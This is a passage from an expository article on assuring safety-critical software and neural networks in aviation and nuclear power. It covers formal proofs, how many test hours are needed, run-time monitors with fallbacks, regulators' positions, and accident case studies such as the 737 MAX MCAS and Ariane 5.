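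Proof tools have also found unwanted behaviour in other collision avoidance networks. Engineers who analysed a network from Boeing confirmed that it always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but found that it could fail to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

Networks that process camera images are much harder to verify. ACAS Xu's networks have only a few inputs, such as distance, direction and speed, so engineers can state exactly which situations a proof should cover. The network in Paul and colleagues' 2026 study came from researchers who wanted to analyse it with Marabou, Reluplex's successor. To keep the network simple, they reduced each image from 32,768 pixels to 128 before feeding it in, and used hidden layers of just 16, 8 and 8 units.

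Newer tools can handle much larger networks, but mostly for the local results that EASA described. These tend to concern small changes to individual pixels, whereas images from a camera in service can change in brightness or viewing angle. Nobody has a formula for all possible pictures of a runway, so it is unclear what a proof about all of them would cover. The talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* identifies describing the operating conditions accurately as a central challenge.

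As of 2026, proofs that cover the whole operating range are practical for small neural networks with a few well-defined inputs, but large networks that process camera images still depend mostly on tests.

### How many hours without a failure

Suppose testers run a system for a long time and it never fails. If failures occur at random at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). To be confident at level *C* that the true rate is below *r*, the testers need this chance to be no more than 1 − *C*. This gives:

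*t* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

For 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. The following table applies the formula to the failure rates that aviation allows for each severity of failure:

| Allowed failures per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (minor) | 4,605 | 6 months | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 460,500 | 53 years | 19 days |
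| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 46 million | 5,250 years | 5 years |
| 1 in a billion (catastrophic) | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would need to see a failure, and got similarly long times. The table assumes that no failure occurs. If the system does fail and developers fix it, they have a new system and can't simply carry over the test hours from the old one. This is a particular problem for a trained model, since retraining may change its behaviour on any input.

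Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same limit by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much confidence a successful test should give someone who began with no particular view of the software's reliability. In their model, after *T* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is *T* / (*T* + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion.

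### Ways around the limit

One reply is to collect the hours in simulation. At 1,000 times normal speed, 525 simulators would complete 4.6 billion hours in a year. Jon Damush, head of the avionics company uAvionix, told the same panel as Ford that certification needs to accept more simulation evidence because physical testing cannot keep up.

Durand and colleagues use a method that needs far fewer runs. It searches for the conditions in which the system is most likely to fail, tests those more often, and then weights the results by how common the conditions are in real flights. If fog combined with a low sun occurs on one approach in a million, and the system fails in 100 of 1,000 simulated approaches under those conditions, they contribute one failure per 10 million approaches.

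The weak point is the simulator. If it omits a real situation that makes the system fail once in 100 million hours, that situation alone puts the failure rate at ten times the limit for catastrophic failures, however many simulated hours the system has passed. Durand and colleagues would have developers validate the simulator with flight tests, but those tests are unlikely to include anything so rare.

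Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know that a careful team developed it, or that similar systems have worked well. Littlewood and Strigini's model can include such knowledge. But for testers to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of surviving a billion hours, they would need to start with confidence equivalent to about 999,999,000 hours of testing. Almost all of their final confidence would then come from what they believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini considered several sources for such a belief, including good development practices and experience with earlier products, and found none that justified this much confidence.

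A proof can do more than testing, because it covers rare inputs as well as common ones. But one of its assumptions may be wrong, and testing cannot show that the chance of this is below one in a billion.

Designers can also lower the target a model must meet by arranging the aircraft so that the model's failure is less serious. In an example from Durand and colleagues, conventional equipment limits and monitors a model that detects runways. Failing to detect a runway then counts as a major failure, with a target of one in 10,000 approaches. Developers could support this target with about 46,000 failure-free approaches, which is feasible. However, the lower target has to come from a safety assessment of the surrounding equipment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower assurance level merely because a model is part of a larger system.

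A model could run on ordinary flights without controlling anything while engineers compared its answers with what the crew did. If 5,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would collect the 46 million hours needed to test the limit on hazardous failures in about three years. Collecting the 4.6 billion hours needed for catastrophic failures would take about 307 years.

None of these replies offers a way to show by measurement alone that software meets the catastrophic target, so regulators came to rely on development evidence for the most critical software. Development evidence doesn't show a failure rate of one in a billion either, as people who favour judging behaviour can fairly point out. But reviewers can read conventional code and find what it would do in a situation that no test included, as with the bench-mode line. For a large neural network, they have no readable program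 and, so far, no proof that covers all its inputs.

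## The view that untraceable components should be kept out of critical functions

Engineers can design a system so that its safety does not depend on a neural network, even if nobody can read the network or prove what it will do on every input. The most cautious engineers would either keep trained models out of critical functions or allow them only under a run-time monitor that can overrule them. EASA's guidance and the draft aviation standard already impose part of this restriction through their level C limit.

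With a run-time monitor in place, developers have to show that the aircraft stays safe even if the network does something dangerous, rather than show everything the network might do. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the surrounding architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety.

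### How a monitor and a fallback work

The main standard for this arrangement is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, from the standards organisation ASTM. The current edition dates from 2021. The committee wrote the standard with drones in mind, though it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft.

Suppose a neural network flies a survey drone low over the countryside, and the safety assessment requires the drone to stay at least 100 ft above the ground. The system would work like this:

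1. An input manager checks the sensor readings. It rejects a compass heading of 400 degrees, for example, and checks that the measured height and vertical speed are consistent.
2. The network calculates a command, such as a descent at 50 ft per second.
3. A safety monitor compares the drone's height with a trigger threshold, which is above the 100 ft limit to leave time to react.
4. A switch passes the network's command to the controls if the drone is above the threshold. Otherwise it passes on a command from a simple recovery function.
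5. The recovery function levels the wings and climbs. When the drone is safely above the threshold again, the monitor may give control back to the network.

The safety assessment sets an assurance level based on the harm the network could do if it failed, and developers build everything except the network to that level. A reviewer can trace the 100 ft limit from the safety assessment to a line of code in the monitor.

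On flat ground, the threshold depends on the descent speed *v*, the delay *t* before the climb command takes effect, and the upward acceleration *a* that the drone can manage:

threshold = 100 + *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

For a drone descending at 50 ft per second, with a delay of one second and an acceleration of 16 ft per second squared, the threshold is about 228 ft. At 100 ft per second, the threshold rises to about 513 ft, and a drone whose recovery was triggered at 228 ft would hit the ground. ASTM therefore requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and allows thresholds that change during flight.

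Designers must also work out where the monitor can detect trouble and where the recovery function can keep the drone safe. They may use the system only where both are possible. This would rule out places missing from the terrain map and valleys with sides too steep for the drone to climb over.

This design lets a company retrain the network with less recertification, because the monitor and fallback stay the same. But safety then depends mostly on those two parts. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours. To meet a target of one catastrophe in a billion hours, the monitor and fallback must stop all but one in a million of those commands. If the network and monitor share a sensor, a single fault could cause both the dangerous command and the failure to stop it.

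### What has flown

ASTM gives the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16 fighters as an example of a system of this kind. When a crash is imminent, it hands control from the pilot to an autopilot that steers away from the ground. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. Engineers have since adapted the idea for light aircraft and drones.

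In this example the untraceable component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no machine learning. The example shows that a traced program can guard against an unpredictable controller when the hazard is terrain, which engineers can map in advance. The same paper considers run-time monitoring the most likely way to certify neural network controllers in the near term.

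Monitors for AI have been used less in flight. The German Aerospace Center tested one during a three-year study of urban air transport, and Aerospace America reports that the monitor successfully supervised an AI function in flight. The report gives no figures for missed failures or false alarms, so it shows the arrangement can work but not how reliable it is.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes the precautions for a planned test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. A monitor would prevent collisions, but a safety pilot would also be ready to take over at any time. The team would fly only in daylight and try every scenario in simulation first.

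### The nuclear regulators' position

CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) is a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators. It is not binding. It sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person:

| | AI informs a person's decision | AI acts with little or no supervision |
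|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Developers may have more freedom | People have less time to correct a fault, so the plant must keep the AI up to date |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | People must check the output thoroughly before using it, for example when AI helps design a safety system | The AI must work properly, or sturdier systems must limit the damage, for example when AI controls or protects a reactor |

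The regulators do not ban AI from any named function. They write that it would be "very challenging to justify" where the consequences of failure are too high, and that in some cases no conventional system could step in to prevent those consequences. Category A functions such as tripping a reactor are the clearest candidates, for three reasons that the paper gives:

- Nobody has a method for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail, so a plant could not show that it meets a target such as one failure in 1,000 demands.
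- AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance.
- Engineering standards call for the simplest suitable technology. Comparing coolant pressure with a limit does not need a neural network.

A nuclear plant already has something like ASTM's architecture. An AI could adjust the reactor's power while a separate, conventional protection system remained able to drop the control rods. Putting the AI inside the protection system would weaken the layer meant to protect against its mistakes.

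Separation still leaves some risk. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then trips more often and causes the reactor to trip too. Suppose the protection system fails once in 1,000 demands. If trips rise from one a year to three, the expected time between protection failures drops from 1,000 years to about 333, even though the protection system itself is unchanged.

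### What regulators have accepted so far

In October 2024 the NRC finished reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, though more guidance may help in some areas. According to Nuclear Engineering International, one of these is software for safety-related applications. The NRC's Matt Dennis said in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) that the regulations are flexible enough, but that explainability is a more nuanced problem. This is compatible with the joint paper's caution, because a company that is allowed to propose an AI system still has to find convincing evidence that it is safe.

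British regulators are interested in more ambitious uses. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project to move gradually towards AI that has more autonomy and whose failure would have more serious consequences. ONR reports that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure AI where failure would have significant consequences, but it sees signs that the right architecture could make some applications safe enough. It found only limited examples of AI operating at nuclear installations, particularly in safety-related functions.

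The project studied two uses of AI. In the first, AI would examine X-ray images of welds, and a radiographer would review the images it flagged but only a sample of those it cleared. In the second, AI would help characterise and sort radioactive waste. ONR found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, but this finding was not an approval.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published general considerations for using AI in nuclear power. According to ONR, the IAEA was still preparing a further document on safety and security in April 2026.

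AI assistants have spread faster. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports the launch of one in August. By October, nearly all 94 American reactors had been offered AI for their operations and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). A virtual assistant is very different from a protection system. Zaremba's *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (2026) describes a plan for AI to control reactors, announced by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the announcement doesn't mean that a regulator has approved the plan.

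### Failures that a monitor cannot recognise

A monitor can enforce a height limit because height is easy to measure, but it has more trouble catching a plausible wrong answer. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, treats undetectable failures in safety-critical functions as the highest risk and says AI may not be feasible in some of these functions.

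If the camera model mistakes a motorway for a runway, a monitor could catch the error without analysing the image, by comparing the aircraft's satellite position with a database of runways. But no database lists a person who has just walked onto the runway. To check the network's output that the runway is clear, the monitor would need to detect people, which is the task that required a neural network. A second network would be just as hard to trace and might miss the same person in the same poor light.

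Adelard suggests that a simpler, more explainable model, such as a decision tree, could have a veto over a neural network. It proposes this for systems whose failures are tolerable, for example because they can stop safely. Tree-based methods tend to be inefficient on images, so the approach is least helpful for camera data.

Defenders of monitors can reply that the monitor may have an easier task. A laser scanner could detect any solid object on the runway without deciding whether it is a person. Similarly, in one of the waste-sorting systems in ONR's project, a model picks out target items visually, currently detecting about 80% of them, and a conventional gamma detector then checks their radioactivity.

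Where there is no easier question, the cautious answer is to leave the function to people or conventional equipment. ASTM's rule leads to the same result, because designers may not use the system where the monitor cannot detect misbehaviour. But a blanket ban would also rule out uses of AI that make work safer. In an example from the joint regulators' paper, AI keeps workers away from hazardous material in a glove box, a sealed container that people reach into through fitted gloves. The reduction in radiation dose could easily outweigh a negligible risk of damage to the box.

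### When the override is the hazard

A laser scanner that reacts to any solid object would also abort landings because of harmless debris. A monitor that checks the aircraft ten times a second and triggers wrongly only once in a million checks will still interrupt the flight about every 28 hours. These interruptions can be dangerous, because a sudden climb could put the aircraft in the path of another.

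ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the network and the fallback. Designers can reduce false alarms by triggering the fallback later, but this leaves less time to recover. The F-16 system makes this compromise by waiting until after a pilot would normally have reacted.

The problem is smaller in a reactor, where shutting down is usually safe. Adelard describes an AI that can trip a reactor system, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. If the AI can add trips but never block one, the plant keeps its existing protection when the AI misses a trip. False alarms would still cause outages, and operators would have to avoid weakening the conventional backup just because the AI usually acts first.

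### When advice becomes control

An AI that only gives advice can get approval more easily because a person is supposed to check it. The joint regulators' paper warns that people may stop checking a system that usually works well. Suppose an AI gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 cases and operators catch 99% of these errors, so one case in 100,000 gets through. If the AI stays the same but the operators later catch only half, one case in 2,000 gets through, 50 times as many.

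Defenders can reply that a plant should treat the human check as part of the safety system, with its own requirements and tests. Managers could insert known errors into the advice during training and measure how many the operators catch. ONR expects companies to consider how reliance on AI will affect staff skills over time and to reassess a system before moving it to a new use.

ONR also suggests that companies start with strict controls and relax some of them as they gain experience. This is reasonable if they reassess the risk each time they relax one. Gradual changes in habits that nobody records are harder to handle. When operators stop checking the advice, the requirements and code stay the same, so a process triggered only by software changes will not lead to a new safety assessment.

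## When changed requirements escaped safety reassessment

A safety assessment can also go out of date when the software does change. Before making a change, engineers are supposed to work out what else they must review, retest or reassess, and trace links help with this change impact analysis. But software that met its requirements has caused the loss of aircraft and spacecraft because nobody traced a changed or reused requirement to the hazard it affected.

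### Following a change through the record

Suppose the manufacturer of the landing gear warning raises the altitude limit in H1 from 1,000 to 1,500 ft. An engineer can follow the links from H1 down to L1 and L2, then to line 2 of the code, and then to tests T1 to T4. L3 and line 1 deal with the age of the sensor reading, so the team can leave them alone.

Rerunning the linked tests is not enough. T1 to T3 use 900 ft, and T4 uses 1,500 ft, which is not below the new limit. All four give the same result under either limit, so they would pass even if the programmer forgot to change the code. Somebody has to reread the tests and add one at, say, 1,200 ft.

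The links also lead up to S1. DO-178C's trace data stop there, but the engineer should continue to the safety assessment. If crews often lower the wheels at about 1,400 ft, the horn will now sound on many normal approaches, and the crews will learn to ignore it.

Someone also has to decide how big the change is. For aircraft already in service, US regulations separate minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, from major ones. The manufacturer normally proposes the category, and the regulator gives minor changes much less attention. During development, the company's own engineers usually decide whether a change is big enough to reopen the safety assessment, and they have to decide before doing the analysis they would need to know how much it matters.

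### The 737 MAX and its automatic nose-down function

Boeing developed the 737 MAX from the 737 Next Generation and gave it larger engines. Tests and analysis showed that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like the older model that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

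Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It activated only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and the high g-force of such a turn, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and extended MCAS to cover this. An aircraft can approach a stall in straight flight, where the g-force is normal, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition. The stabiliser also has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

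The limit applied to each activation. If a pilot used the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. The stabiliser could move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down. Without any correction, reaching that point would have taken seven activations under the old limit but only two under the new one.

MCAS also relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Control of MCAS alternated between two flight control computers from flight to flight. Each computer used the sensor on its own side and did not compare its readings with the other sensor's.

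### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a newly installed left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to KNKT, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations to find the solution, which was to cut electric power to the stabiliser trim. They landed safely in Jakarta.

A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, counts more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in about the last six minutes of the flight. The captain countered them, but after he handed over control, the first officer did not trim enough to cancel them. The force needed on the control column reached 103 pounds, while regulations allow 75 pounds for a short time. The aircraft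 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. This crew did cut off the electric trim, but the nose was already trimmed too far down. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed electric trim working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two 737 MAX crashes to 346.

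The software worked as specified on both flights. When it received a high reading, it moved the stabiliser at the specified rate, stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later. It would have passed tests based on the requirements. KNKT criticised the design for allowing a single sensor failure to activate MCAS, and both agencies found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing's safety assessment assumed.

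### Which ratings Boeing revisited

After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives their findings. Boeing had analysed combinations of failures using revision C of the MCAS requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after revision C.

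| Record | What happened after the low-speed extension | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Functional hazard assessment, which rates each failure | Boeing reviewed it and kept the rating | KNKT, NTSB |
| System safety assessment for the stabiliser | Boeing did not update it | KNKT, Joint Authorities Technical Review |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | Boeing did not update it | Joint Authorities Technical Review |
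| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Boeing did not add the extension | Joint Authorities Technical Review |
| Description of the flight control system | Boeing updated it and gave it to the FAA | KNKT |
| Draft manual for pilots | Boeing removed the information about MCAS | Joint Authorities Technical Review |

Boeing did reassess the hazard, but the sources disagree about how well. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator after the change in March 2016, and that Boeing left the ratings as they were. KNKT writes that Boeing had considered an unwanted movement of 2.5 degrees but had only simulated one of 0.6 degrees. If KNKT is right, the test that supported the rating did not include the 2.5-degree movement, the most important figure in the change.

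Boeing considered high speed the critical case and concluded that adding low-speed values did not require a new safety assessment. This view had some basis, because the force on a control surface grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so 0.6 degrees at one speed has about the same effect as 2.4 degrees at half that speed. But the comparison covers only a single movement, and the pilots had to deal with repeated movements.

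Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major in normal flight, which allowed a probability of up to one in 100,000 per flight hour. With that rating, Boeing also did not have to do the analyses most likely to show that the rating was wrong, such as a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a dangerous event to the failures that could cause it. KNKT points out that the more rigorous analyses required for hazardous failures could have revealed that MCAS depended on one sensor.

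Boeing rated the failure as hazardous in a wider range of flight conditions, which limited its probability to one in 10 million. It assumed that an aircraft had a one in 1,000 chance of being in those conditions, so the failure itself only had to be rarer than one in 10,000. The international panel objected that the one in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

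Sensor statistics alone might not have changed the design. Boeing counted 25 false or unexpected stall warnings, mostly from sensor failures, in over 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one every 9.6 million hours, close to the limit for a hazardous failure. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the design regardless of the sensor's record, because the rules don't allow a single failure to have catastrophic effects.

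### Four seconds to react

The "major" rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement within about one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees before the pilots corrected it.

Under the original limit, MCAS would have stopped by itself after 2.2 seconds, so a slow pilot response would have made little difference. The new limit let it run for 9.3 seconds, which made safety depend much more on the unchanged assumption about pilots.

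The first Lion Air crew took minutes to work out what was happening. On the next day's flight, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds but did not use the electric trim until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. The House Transportation Committee reports that a Boeing test pilot had earlier taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic.

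Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and decided that several would be no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balanced flight each time. The NTSB also found that the test pilots in the simulator only had to deal with the moving stabiliser, not the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes.

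### What the FAA knew

According to KNKT, Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the low-speed extension and the 2.5-degree limit. *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020), which covers an investigation by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, reports that key certification engineers did not know about the change and that Boeing submitted no documents detailing it. The claim about documents seems to conflict with the updated system description that KNKT mentions, though the two sources may be referring to different kinds of document.

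Several FAA engineers said they first saw a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

The FAA had also delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. At first it kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but it later delegated those too. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The international panel believed that direct FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

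### Could tracing have prevented it?

The panel found that not all of Boeing's requirements were traceable, and that Boeing kept assumptions in separate documents called coordination sheets instead of in its requirements database. An engineer who changed 0.6 to 2.5 would have found no link from that number to the assumption about pilots, or from that assumption to the major rating.

Adding those links would have made the change harder to treat as routine. But Boeing reviewed the rating and left it unchanged, so a link that only prompted the same review might not have changed the result. Reassessing the change also required simulating the full movement repeatedly, with ordinary airline pilots at the controls and all the alarms that a bad sensor sets off. The panel wanted the reviewers to be independent of the design team, because each team at Boeing both designed its system and assessed its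 safety.

The unchanged angle-of-attack sensor was a separate problem. Under the Changed Product Rule, which governs new versions of certified aircraft, a manufacturer reassesses what it changes and the areas affected by the change. MCAS did not affect the sensor, so this review did not cover it. But a sensor fault that had previously caused false warnings could now also make MCAS move the tail. The panel recommended that manufacturers also review "areas affecting a change". In the trace record, an engineer would have to follow each input of the new function back to its source and check what happens if that source is wrong.

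### The redesign and the reforms

The FAA's (2022) summary of the work to return the aircraft to service lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser as safety issues. Boeing changed all three. According to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, the revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser too far for pilots to override with the control column.

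The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Under the act, the FAA must require a system safety assessment that uses realistic pilot response times for each significant design change to an existing type of airliner. Manufacturers must update the assessment when they make further significant changes and give the FAA the assumptions behind it. The act also calls for traceable documents that explain changes to the design and to the safety assessment. These provisions cover most of what went wrong with revision D, but the FAA still has to judge which changes are significant, and it can do so only for changes it knows about.

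In April 2024 the FAA extended its safety management system requirement to aircraft manufacturers, requiring them to have an organised way of finding and controlling risks. In August 2024 it revised section 25.1309 to include the ban on catastrophic single failures in the regulation itself. An advisory group had recommended changes to that section more than 20 years earlier, and the international panel had criticised the delay.

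The Changed Product Rule, which let the sensor escape review, has been slower to change. Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concludes that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The inspector general's office recommended updating the rule, and its website still lists the recommendation as open.

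### Ariane 5: a requirement that outlived its purpose

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket made its first flight on 4 June 1996 with navigation software from Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignition sequence began, both navigation computers shut down. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

The inquiry board, led by Jacques-Louis Lions, blamed a function that aligned the navigation system before launch. On Ariane 4, the function kept running until about 40 seconds into the flight so that controllers could restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without a long realignment. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this, but the engineers kept the function because they were reluctant to change software that had worked well.

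One of the function's calculations converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The programmers had protected four of the seven variables at risk of exceeding such a limit. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, because analysis showed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast.

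When the number became too large, the backup computer failed first, and the active one, running identical software, failed a fraction of a second later. The specification required a navigation computer to stop if it detected such an error, on the assumption that the cause would be a random hardware fault. The code met this requirement too. The active computer then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.

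Backward tracing could have caught this if the engineers had traced the software to Ariane 5's own requirements. They would have found no reason to run the alignment function after lift-off and could have switched it off. If they had copied the Ariane 4 requirements along with the code, every trace link would have been complete, but the problem would have remained.

The more important missing link was between the unprotected number and the trajectory that made it safe to leave unprotected. The engineers had recorded their reasoning, but the board found that it was effectively buried in a mass of documents and that the code did not refer to it. The customer and supplier had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation system's specification, so no requirement led testers to try it. The full flight simulations used simulated navigation units instead of the real ones. The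 board concluded that testing the real equipment with the expected trajectory could have exposed the fault.

### Mars Polar Lander: a warning that never reached the programmers

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander as it arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999. The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found that the most probable cause of the loss was a false signal from the lander's legs.

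Each leg had a sensor to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut off the descent engines. Engineers knew from tests that the jolt of unfolding the legs, about 1,500 metres above the ground, could briefly trigger the sensors. The system requirements stated that the software must not use the sensor data until just before landing, at a height later set at 40 metres. The system requirements did not explain that this rule guarded against false signals from the unfolding legs, and the software requirements did not mention those signals.

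To keep the computer's workload steady, the programmers had the software start checking the sensors early but ignore the results until the lander was 40 metres above the surface. But the software stored any touchdown signal from earlier in the descent. If the legs triggered a sensor as they unfolded, the software would have shut off the engines at 40 metres, when the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. Falling the rest of the way in Martian gravity, it would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second, rather than the roughly 2.4 metres per second it was designed for.

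This time, engineers lost meaning as they refined one requirement into another, although nobody had enlarged or reused a requirement. A trace table could have linked the system requirement to the software requirements, and a reviewer who saw only the words might have accepted the link. To notice what was missing, the reviewer needed to know the reason for the 40-metre rule. A requirement to discard any touchdown signal generated before the lander reached that height would have given the testers something specific to check.

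In one test of the lander, engineers had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, so the test could not reveal the false signals. After correcting the wiring, they repeated the landing part of the test but not the part in which the legs unfold. A change impact analysis should have shown that the wiring error invalidated both parts.

### The A320 recall

In late November 2025, Airbus and EASA ordered urgent work on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. A JetBlue A320 had suddenly pitched down the month before, injuring passengers, and Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer. For most of the aircraft, the fix was to restore the previous software version.

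That remedy suggests that an update had made the computer more vulnerable, but it does not show that Airbus changed a requirement without reassessing the hazard. The engineers might have reassessed it and underestimated the effect of radiation, or the code might have failed to meet an adequate requirement. It is unclear from the announcements which of these happened, so the recall is a reason to examine software updates carefully but weak evidence about tracing.

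### What this means for retraining

Boeing's change to MCAS altered a few numbers in a table. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so developers need to run the whole test set again, which is often easy once they have the images. It is harder to find out whether the new model still fits the assumptions in the safety assessment.

Suppose the company with the runway model tests two versions on the same 10,000 images, 200 of them taken at night:

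| | Errors in all images | Errors at night |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 (0.2%) | 2 (1%) |
| Retrained model | 12 (0.12%) | 10 (5%) |

If the safety assessment assumes an error rate of no more than 2% at night and the retrained model exceeds it, the hazard rating loses that support. This is true even if the model makes fewer errors overall, which a manager might well call a small improvement. A link from the rating to that assumption, and from the assumption to the night images, would give the company a specific reason to stop the release.

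The company could set such limits before retraining, so that nobody has to decide afterwards whether the change is small. It would also need to recheck assumptions about the people and equipment around the model. If the old model's errors lasted for one image and the new model's last for five seconds, pilots, or a monitor designed for the old errors, may respond too late, even if the new model makes fewer errors overall.

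This only works for assumptions that somebody has written down, and it must also cover changes outside the model. If the company moves the same model to an aircraft that approaches faster or carries its camera higher, comparing the weights will show no difference, just as comparing the code would have shown none when Ariane 4's software moved to Ariane 5.

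## Whether tracing makes software safer

A trace link to the right assumption might have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, but accidents are a poor measure of how much tracing helps because investigators rarely study successful flights. Companies that trace thoroughly also tend to review and test thoroughly. If their software is safer, tracing may be one of the causes or just something careful companies do.

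### A controlled experiment on maintenance

The best direct evidence concerns changes to existing programs. In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) gave 71 participants real maintenance tasks from two programs, a project scheduler and the iTrust health records system. Half the tasks came with trace links, and on those participants worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

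The researchers decided which tasks had links, so better developers choosing to trace can't explain the result. But the size of the effect on an aircraft project is hard to estimate. Participants sketched their solutions on paper to keep programming skill out of the comparison, so they could not run or test them. If developers got 40 changes in 100 right without links and 60 with them, reviewers and testers on a certified project would catch some of the wrong changes in both groups, and the difference in the delivered software would probably be smaller.

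Participants also received ready-made links, whereas engineers on a real project depend on links that colleagues may have recorded years ago and not updated since. The experiment measured whether changes were correct, which is only part of whether they were safe.

*Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?* describes an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, with 52 participants and also using two outside projects. A repeat by another group, on software that controls a machine, would add more evidence.

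### Defects in open-source projects

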